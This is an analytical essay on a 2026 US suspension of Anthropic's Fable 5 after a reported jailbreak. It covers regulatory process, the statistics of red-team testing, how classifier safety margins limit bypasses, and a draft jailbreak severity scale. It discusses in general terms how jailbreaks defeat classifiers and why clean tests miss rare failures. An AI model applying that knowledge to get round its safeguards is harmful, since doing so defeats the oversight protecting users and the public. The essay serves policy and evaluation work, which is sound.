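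A rule that restricts a model once anyone finds a way past its safeguards would also be a poor way to tell dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose 200 people independently test a model's safeguards, and each has a 2 percent chance of finding some narrow way through. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 percent. Nearly every model would fail, so failing would be weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

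The government can answer that it never adopted this rule. Officials said that rival models were less capable, so their rule may have been to withdraw a model only if it would be dangerous without its safeguards and someone had bypassed them. That rule would leave older models available. But Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that if Mythos is not powerful enough to justify drastic action, the next model will be, or the one after that. The article was responding to people who thought the government had overreacted, but its argument also helps Anthropic, because even the narrower rule would soon cover every new frontier model.

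A strong believer in precaution could accept that result. If nobody can build safeguards that hold, perhaps developers should not release models that depend on them. Anthropic's argument persuades only people who already think new models are worth some risk.

It is more convincing as an argument for distinguishing between bypasses. Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak lets a user do the routine work blocked by that margin, but doesn't unlock the abilities the classifiers exist to guard. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got no further than this. If so, a bypass can be real and still nearly harmless, and officials have to look at what it unlocked. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's account at the time. A week after the shutdown,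 Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* noted that it was still unclear whether the jailbreak was severe, or was a jailbreak at all.

Katie Moussouris went further than Anthropic, writing in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, because the researchers had made requests that defenders need a model to answer. She was about half right, since Anthropic's new classifier appears to block the technique but also interrupts harmless work more often.

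### The people a restriction harms

Sunstein's point that precautions carry risks of their own applies to everyone who loses access to a model. Security professionals made the most specific claims of this kind in June, in the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised the letter, and nearly 150 people had signed it by June 16. They wrote that defenders need AI to find and fix flaws faster than their adversaries, and that research like Amazon's is meant to support continuous improvement, "not to ban the technology".

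Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that they also feared developers would strip later models of abilities that defenders rely on, to avoid punishment for building a model that can identify vulnerabilities. Moussouris had seen a related problem in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on arms and technology exports, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks, and she was among the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

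The letter had critics within the profession. SC Media quotes Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security company Embroidery, as saying that the letter's statements "contradict each other". The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, but also that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. Defenders lost little if other models are nearly as good, but if those models are much worse, attackers stood to gain a good deal from a bypass.

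Considering the two models separately resolves some of the tension. Fable 5 already passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout, so withdrawing Fable 5 had little effect on that work for security teams and biologists. Losing Mythos 5 affected security teams more, but only those in the selected organisations that had it. Korman also notes that most defenders had no access to Mythos in the first place. Most of the harm probably fell on people who used Fable 5 for ordinary programming, research and office work.

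Any decision about a model should take these losses into account, but they do not show that the government should bear the burden of proof. If people can be harmed both by restricting a model and by leaving it available, the natural conclusion is to weigh those harms, as the second position requires. A presumption in favour of availability needs a further reason, such as that officials tend to overlook the harm that restriction causes. They plausibly do, since the public will blame an official who leaves a model available before a major attack, whereas nobody may ever learn which flaws went unrepaired because a model was unavailable.

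### Investment and the security of a clearance

Developers spend heavily on a model before it earns anything. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that developers recover a significant part of the cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball also doubts that anyone will build $100 billion data centres to serve whichever hundred companies the government allows. OpenAI had recently hired him as head of strategic futures, so he has an interest in the matter.

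Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $1.3 billion, evenly over four months. The table shows the effect of a suspension that starts three days after launch, if the lost sales never return.

| Restriction | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.3 billion | $300 million profit |
| Nineteen days | $1.09 billion | about $90 million profit |
| Permanent ban | about $30 million | about $970 million loss |

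In this example, a short suspension removes more than two thirds of the profit, but the developer would still have reason to build the model. A ban loses the developer almost the whole investment. The argument from investment is therefore much weaker against a suspension than against a ban. It is weaker still if customers buy later instead, or if the government also delays rival models, which keeps the first model ahead for longer.

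In June, nobody could tell whether the suspension was a pause or a ban, because the order had no end date. Hayden Field, a journalist whom Tsai quotes, wrote after two weeks of talks that nobody knew when the models would return, or whether they would. An investor has to treat an open-ended suspension as a pause with some chance of becoming a ban. Setting a date when the restriction lapses, unless the government renews it and gives reasons, would remove much of that uncertainty.

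Developers might also stop submitting models to a voluntary review if clearance offers no protection. Submitting a model shows government testers its weaknesses, which officials could later cite in an order. So far, however, OpenAI has given CAISI time to test GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised the government earlier access than before. Fear of an order can evidently produce cooperation, just as a promise of security can, though companies that cooperate out of fear may volunteer less about what worries them. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default" and asked for a repeatable one.

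There is modest evidence that clear rules help. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* finds that developers have generally delayed or withheld fewer models in the EU and UK over time, and suggests this may be partly because regulators clarified data protection law. Another explanation it offers is that AI companies have become more commercial and better at compliance, and the data apparently cannot distinguish between the two.

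If reviewers could not reverse a clearance without proof of harm, they would have good reason to take longer before giving one. A developer may prefer a quick approval that the government can suspend over a firm one that takes a year.

### Slower progress and foreign rivals

Cowen wrote in The Free Press that the June order was the kind of move that could "cripple AI progress" in the United States and around the world. He also disclosed there that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. In a March column for the same publication, he had argued that it is tempting for the government to slow AI but that America's enemies will not do the same.

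Cowen explains his reasoning more fully in *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he shares with Alex Tabarrok. He argues that the government wants the main AI companies to stay in business, recruit foreign talent and sell abroad, and that a ban on foreign users works against all three. The ban is also hard to enforce, because a foreign attacker can fake citizenship or hire an American. Since no model is immune to jailbreaks, Cowen expects the same situation to recur, with the companies and the government in a weaker position each time. He rejects what he calls "safetyism" and accepts that this means taking some risks.

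The point about enforcement holds against a limit by nationality, but not against the complete shutdown that happened. Cowen also guessed that the government would harden some of its systems and then let the model return, perhaps with additional safeguards. The model returned with a new safeguard in less than three weeks. An interruption that short would cripple progress only if it recurred often or badly frightened investors.

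After Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, President Trump responded with the competition argument. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on September 13, though he conceded that some regulation was needed, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he dismissed the companies' concerns as "a hoax". His remarks show how much weight the argument carries in Washington. They do not show that he consistently holds the third position, because he was discussing the pace of development rather than the withdrawal of a reviewed model, and his own administration had ordered the June suspension.

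Several writers dispute the argument itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the common belief that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concludes that safety rules affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race at every opportunity, which is a reason to check their claims but not to assume they are false.

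For a short suspension, the size of the effect matters more than the motives. The June order mainly stopped customers from using two models. If Chinese developers are six months behind, then even stopping all of Anthropic's research for nineteen days would have used up about a tenth of the company's lead, and other American developers would have kept working. The bar on Anthropic's foreign staff could have done more damage had it lasted, because it affected the people who build the next model. The competition argument is stronger against a permanent ban on every model at this level.

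### When the first proof could be the catastrophe

"Harm shown" can mean that someone has already been harmed, or that someone has demonstrated that the model makes serious harm possible. Anthropic appealed to both meanings on June 12, when it said that it had received no report of a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and that the findings it had seen gave an attacker nothing specific to Mythos.

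The first meaning works only when early harms are small. Suppose officials act after three confirmed incidents. If each is a fraud that costs $1 million, the wait costs $3 million. But if each is an attack on a power grid that costs $100 billion, waiting for even one costs $100 billion. Small software attacks may give warning of large ones, but an attacker with a powerful technique may save it for one big operation, and an engineered pandemic might come with no warning.

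So a defensible version of this position has to accept demonstrations as well as injuries. It then becomes a rule that a reviewed model stays available unless there is serious new evidence against it. "New" would exclude a weakness that the developer disclosed and the reviewers considered. "Serious" is harder to define, but Anthropic and several partners, Amazon among them, have begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks that could help. It would score four things:

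- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could obtain it

Anthropic says every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, which would give Amazon's technique a low score on the first criterion. Moussouris's description of several manual steps suggests a low score on the third. But Anthropic ran those tests and chose Moussouris to read the report. If a developer scores the evidence against its own model, the standard will not satisfy anyone who doubts the developer.

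The draft is also a scale for repairs, and no score on it requires a model to be withdrawn. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A government that waited for such attacks before restricting a model would be using the first meaning of "harm shown" again.

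Confirming how serious a bypass is also takes time, and the model must be either available or suspended in the meantime. A government could suspend a model for a fixed period on a credible report of a serious bypass, and then have to prove its case or restore access. The developer would keep most of the protection it wants, and the government could act before a disaster happened. Someone who holds the third position strictly would object that the government could still act before proving anything. The security professionals might object too, since they asked for "appropriate time given to remediate" before enforcement.

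Anthropic would probably accept some power of this kind, because it holds the third position only in part. In its statement protesting the order, it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. On June 30 it asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" that apply equally to all frontier developers. It objected to the evidence behind the June order and to the way officials had imposed it.

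## The view that only a statutory process can justify restriction

People who hold the fourth position would object to the June order even if Amazon's report had revealed a serious danger. They accept that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but want a law to set the procedure first, including how a developer can contest the decision. The strict version of this view would bar officials from restricting any model until such a law exists. A milder version would let them act in the meantime if they publish their criteria, give reasons and allow an appeal.

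### What the June directive lacked

The newsletter Transformer made this argument soon after the shutdown. It agreed that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, because private companies should not decide what risks society bears. But it called the directive "entirely arbitrary" because officials had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. It also criticized them for acting after the release, which disrupted customers everywhere.

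A government can be justified in restricting a model after its release. Aviation regulators ground aircraft that have flown for years, but manufacturers and airlines know beforehand which office can do this and under which law. Users of Fable 5 had no reason to expect that the Commerce Department could take it away on a Friday evening.

Anthropic's four tests for a statutory process (that it be transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts) are vague, and the company chose them while protesting an order it wanted lifted. Still, each can be read as a fairly definite requirement.

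| Test | What it would plausibly require | The June directive |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | The government publishes the order and its reasons | The government published neither |
| Fair | The developer sees the evidence and can appeal | Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence; in August, senators were still asking how a company could appeal |
| Clear | Developers know in advance what triggers a restriction and what ends it | Officials had published no trigger and gave two explanations of what would end the suspension |
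| Grounded in technical facts | Testers' findings decide the matter | Officials acted on another company's report; government testers judged Anthropic's fixes later |

The directive was weakest on transparency and clarity. It was stronger on technical grounding, because Amazon's researchers had found a real technique and the models' return depended partly on tests by CAISI and the NSA. The judgment about fairness relies largely on Anthropic's own account of what the government showed it.

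Defenders of process think these requirements also make decisions more accurate. An official who had to write down what the bypass allowed would have needed to compare Fable 5 with weaker models, and that comparison was the main point in dispute. If the government had published its trigger before the launch, Anthropic would have known that one working exploit would lead to suspension, and could have searched harder for one or had a stricter classifier ready.

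### The executive order of June 2, 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House order behind the five-step voluntary review scheme, attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
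2. The director of the NSA makes that determination, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government may work together to choose those partners.

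The 30 days run before the release to partners (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026), so the government would see a model well before the public did. The length looks like a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

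Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of the NSA, an intelligence agency, over a civilian body. The NSA presumably knows more than any civilian regulator about breaking into computers, so it is well placed to judge an AI model's ability to do so. But it does most of its work in secret, so outsiders will have little chance to check its judgments.

The order leaves out what the government should do if the tests go badly. It has no criterion for holding a model back or withdrawing one later. It also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that helped people make pathogens but was poor at hacking.

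The order's bar on mandatory licensing only stops officials from treating section 3, which sets up the review, as authority for a licensing requirement. An agency can still impose one under another law, and section 5 preserves every power agencies already have. On this reading, Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not breach the order when he imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export-control law.

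Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could follow all five steps, hear no objection, launch its model and have it restricted a week later, and the order would give the developer nothing to rely on in court. For someone who wants a statutory process, this is a worse defect than the secrecy of the benchmarks.

The law firm Skadden expects no penalties for companies that stay out of the scheme, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, warns that these companies could find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as trusted partners.

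### The framework finished in August

The agencies had until August 1 to design the scheme. A White House official said they met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Axios also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) adds that the official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results.

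Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the White House briefing on August 4 or heard about it. It reportedly applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and even the developer's employees may have only limited access.

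Officials from several agencies will conduct the review, with no single agency in charge. That could repeat a problem from June, when the officials who received the warning about Fable 5 had apparently taken no part in the earlier tests.

The framework seems to exclude open-weight models. Early review matters most for these models because the government cannot take back the weights once they are published. Nolan notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over their developers anyway. Some people at smaller American companies dislike being left out because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

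The White House has kept the framework document private. The June order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of the records is a seven-page framework dated July 31. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

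The government claimed three exemptions for the framework, which protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged internal communications. The classification claim is awkward because an official had earlier defended keeping an unclassified document secret. The privilege claim is also odd if the seven pages are the ones that officials went over with the companies.

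Protect Democracy had also asked for records showing the scheme's legal authority, and in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) it asserts that there is none. A lack of authority would matter less if the scheme were truly voluntary, because officials hardly need a statute to invite a company to a test. They do need one to punish a company for declining, so the dispute over legal authority depends on whether participation is voluntary.

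People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI have objected to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who expects the framework to be more burdensome than President Biden's, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

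### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next step concerned the companies' conduct and left its own powers alone. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that he has ordered the executive branch to use in place of "artificial intelligence". It fills one page. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

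- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the team and the auditor

The signatories accepted only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

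On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By mid-October the Force had adopted a charter. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

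CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that members of the Force and the six companies agreed on when they met on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for those controls are to be in effect, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

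These commitments are firmer than the Accord's were in September, and the audits could eventually supply some of the technical facts that a fair procedure needs. But the company hires the auditor, and none of the four commitments specifies what happens after a bad audit or protects a developer that has passed its audit from an order like the one in June. The Force's warning has the same weakness, since it does not specify what the government would do or under which law.

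### The independence of the reviewers

A procedure can be grounded in technical facts only if the testers are free to report unwelcome findings. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, reports that their position weakened during 2026. In April the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of CAISI's parent institute has also served as the center's acting director. The administration has renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

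The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

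Both predictions could come true. A larger budget would let the center run more tests, but outsiders would still not know whether anyone had softened the results. The simplest safeguard would be to publish the findings, as far as secrecy allows, before officials decide how to respond. AP compares the center to the federal highway safety agency, whose researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards.

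Private evaluators cannot fully replace the center. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent testing firms, but AP notes that the companies can limit those firms' access and stop using them.

The UK's AI Security Institute offers an assessment independent of the US government. Anthropic says the institute helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But the US government asked Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to withhold their latest models from the institute, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed the ban in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph.

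A government may have good reason to keep a powerful hacking tool even from an ally. But in this case the government was asking companies to turn away the institute, one of the few reviewers that could contradict its own. The episode ended well for the institute because a minister had the standing to lobby the White House. A small developer or a university laboratory would not have that standing.

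### The supply-chain dispute and the question of motive

The testers' independence would matter less if everyone trusted the officials who use their findings. In Anthropic's case, the administration had already given people reason to be suspicious. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, trace the dispute to negotiations over a Defense Department contract. Anthropic did not want the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable.

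On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk to national security" and that no military contractor could do business with it. The Defense Department made the designation under two statutes. Anthropic challenged it in two lawsuits, which had different outcomes.

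| | Case in a California district court | Case in the D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation under one statute and related directives | The designation under the other statute |
| Early ruling | Judge blocked the designation and Trump's directive on March 26 | None reported |
| Outcome | On August 27, the judge struck down the designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors | On September 25, the court upheld the designation |
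| Effect | Contractors may deal with Anthropic | The department may remove Anthropic's products from its own systems |

The California judge found that the department had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. Neither ruling concerned the June directive, which came from a different department under a different law. The rulings don't contradict each other, since the two designations rested on different statutes.

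When the directive arrived on June 12, the government was in court against the company it was restricting and had already lost a preliminary ruling. Transformer concluded that it was hard to tell whether officials had acted for safety or were trying to crush a company they disliked.

Some evidence supports the safety explanation. The warning came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to hold back a comparable model. It also lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. However, it gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, though officials say they asked Anthropic before ordering it. Officials may also have sincerely believed in the danger but been less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with a friendlier company.

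Published criteria would make the motive less important. If the rule had been to suspend any model that produces a working exploit after a bypass, outsiders could have checked whether it applied to Fable 5 and to rival models, without knowing how anyone in the White House felt about Anthropic. Hostile officials could still enforce a good rule selectively by looking harder for flaws in the products of companies they dislike. Testers who examine every covered model in the same way would make that harder.

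### The case for acting without a statute

The strict version of this view is hard to defend in an emergency. Suppose attackers begin using a new bypass to break into hospitals, and no statute covers the case. Congress would not pass one within days, so officials who held the strict view would have to leave the model available while the attacks continued, however good their evidence was. Few people would accept that, and the milder version of the view doesn't require it.

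The example does not justify going without a law in the long run, because a statute can include emergency powers, such as the power to suspend a model immediately for a fixed period. Urgency also did not prevent the administration from explaining itself in June. A written summary of the evidence would have delayed the order by hours at most, and officials could have sent one the following week without help from Congress.

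The government has good reasons to classify its benchmark tasks and some of the results. If it published the tasks, developers could train models to look harmless on them, and attackers would learn which kinds of break-in worry the government most. If it published each model's score, attackers would know which model was most worth jailbreaking. These reasons don't apply to the identity of the deciding official, the length of a suspension or the route of appeal, because disclosing those details wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack.

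The threshold itself is a harder case. Latham & Watkins point to state laws that define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to an EU law that presumes systemic risk above 10^25. An attacker learns nothing useful from these numbers, but they are a crude guide to danger, because a model trained with less computing power may be better at hacking. A threshold based on tested abilities would be more accurate, but the government would have to describe it in general terms if it wanted to keep the tests secret. OpenAI does something like this with the Critical threshold in its framework.

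Defenders of the voluntary scheme can also argue that it adapts faster. The agencies designed it in 60 days, and officials can rewrite its seven pages whenever the technology changes, while a technical threshold fixed in a statute might be out of date before it took effect. Levi and colleagues think the scheme could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, which would make it a useful trial before Congress legislates. But Congress would learn little from the trial if the rules and results stayed secret. A statute could also avoid outdated thresholds by setting the procedure and leaving an agency to update them and publish each change.

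Speed matters to developers too. In the earlier example, a model earned $1.3 billion evenly over four months. If an appeal took 60 days and the model stayed unavailable, the developer would lose about half of that revenue even if it won. A right of appeal would protect developers only if the court or tribunal had to decide within days, which would require judges or experts who could assess a jailbreak that quickly.

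## What a passed safety test shows about a frontier model

An expert who had to assess a jailbreak within days would first need to know what the original review had established. A clean test result can be strong evidence against a common failure but almost no evidence against a rare one. The statistics of testing therefore don't generally support either the defenders of a reviewed model, who treat its clearance as strong evidence of safety, or the catastrophe principle, which gives clearance no weight.

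### What a clean result rules out

The arithmetic of the drug-trial example also applies to models. Suppose reviewers make *n* attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and all of them fail. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the probability that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that keeps this probability at 5 percent or more satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the largest *p* is about 3/*n*.

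If a test of *n* independent trials produces no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, describes it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because no patient has yet had a complication.

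After 3,000 clean attempts, the bound is 0.1 percent, the same as for the 3,000 patients. A model with that failure rate would give dangerous help about 1,000 times in a million attempts after release. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show this. Reviewers would need 3 million clean attempts to lower the bound to one in a million.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change officials' minds, which the bound does not show. The calculation compares two possible models, one of which fails twice as often as the other. The table shows how a clean result changes the odds that reviewers are testing the worse model. The 520 prompts match the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

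| Failure rate of the worse model | Effect of 520 clean prompts on the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Cuts them about fourteenfold | 915 |
| 0.1% | Cuts them by about 23% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | Cuts them by about 3% | 92,097 |

A regulator would need testing to cut the odds that a model is the worse one a hundredfold if those odds began even and releasing the worse model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. Reviewers can achieve that cut with relatively few prompts for failures that happen once in a hundred attempts. For the rarest failures, Kaur concludes that larger sets of prompts are a waste of effort and that the case for safety has to rest on other evidence. These calculations use assumed failure rates because developers publish few real ones.

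In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly address the problem that a test can try far fewer questions than users will ask. They estimated each question's probability of producing a dangerous answer, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the model gave one. This probability is often small but not zero even when the model nearly always refuses. From the ten highest probabilities in a small test, they projected the highest probability in a much larger set of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

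The method improves on counting failures, but about a third of its forecasts underestimated the risk of the worst question. It also assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as the testers did, and that attackers will not adapt.

### Why attackers upset the arithmetic

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the attempts are independent, and test prompts often are not. Testers write many variations of a few originals, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1 percent to roughly 0.34 percent.

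After release, attackers learn from their failures and tell each other what worked. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, a test of 3,000 attempts will record no successes 97 percent of the time, and a million attempts after release will produce about ten. But if one of the successful attackers posts the method, others can succeed nearly every time until the developer blocks it. The total number of successes then depends mostly on how fast the method spreads and how fast the developer responds, neither of which the reviewers measured.

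Skilled testers can adapt too, and their failure to break a model is much better evidence of safety than a clean run through a fixed list. Kaur treats one expert's campaign as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. A single trial can still be strong evidence. If a team would break 90 percent of dangerous models and only 10 percent of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model cuts the odds of danger ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match that when the worse model fails once in a thousand attempts. If the same team would also break 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds by only a third.

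It is hard to say how reassuring the thousands of hours of tests on Fable 5 were. If the government and private teams worked separately, their failure to find a universal jailbreak counts as several trials. But Anthropic did not say in its June statements how often the same teams would have found such a jailbreak in a model known to have one. The earlier worked example assumed that a review catches 80 percent of serious flaws, and outsiders cannot replace that assumption with a measurement. Kaur notes that developers routinely build reference models that would allow this measurement but almost never report the result.

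### What Fable 5's safety margin does

Anthropic expected some attempts to bypass Fable 5's classifiers to succeed. The classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic relied on this safety margin to ensure that most successful bypasses would be of little use to an attacker.

Suppose, to simplify, that a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and a bypass lowers every score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks everything above 80, a dangerous request that scored 90 drops to 70 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 40, which leaves a larger margin, the dangerous request is still blocked at 70, but a harmless one that scored 50 drops to 30 and gets through. The bypass works in both cases, but with the larger margin it only unlocks work that the developer would have been willing to allow.

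Anthropic calls a bypass of this sort minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets through the margin and unlocks one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate because an attacker can do only a limited amount with it. In the example, a universal jailbreak would lower the scores of requests from 90 to below 40 across a whole subject.

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published the types of cybersecurity request that the classifiers are meant to stop.

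| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

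These categories complicate Anthropic's account of June. The classifiers should block exploit development, yet the model wrote code for Amazon's researchers that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still classed the bypass as minor, because much weaker models could write the same code. An official could fairly reply that the classifiers had failed to block what they were meant to block, however little harm resulted. Whether the bypass was minor, or was narrow and harmful, depends on whether one judges it by what an attacker would gain or by the type of request.

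### The proposed severity scale

Anthropic's draft severity scale of July 2026 gives priority to what an attacker would gain. The table shows what earns a low or high score on each of the scale's four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
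| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Assessors may raise the level, for instance when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

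If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

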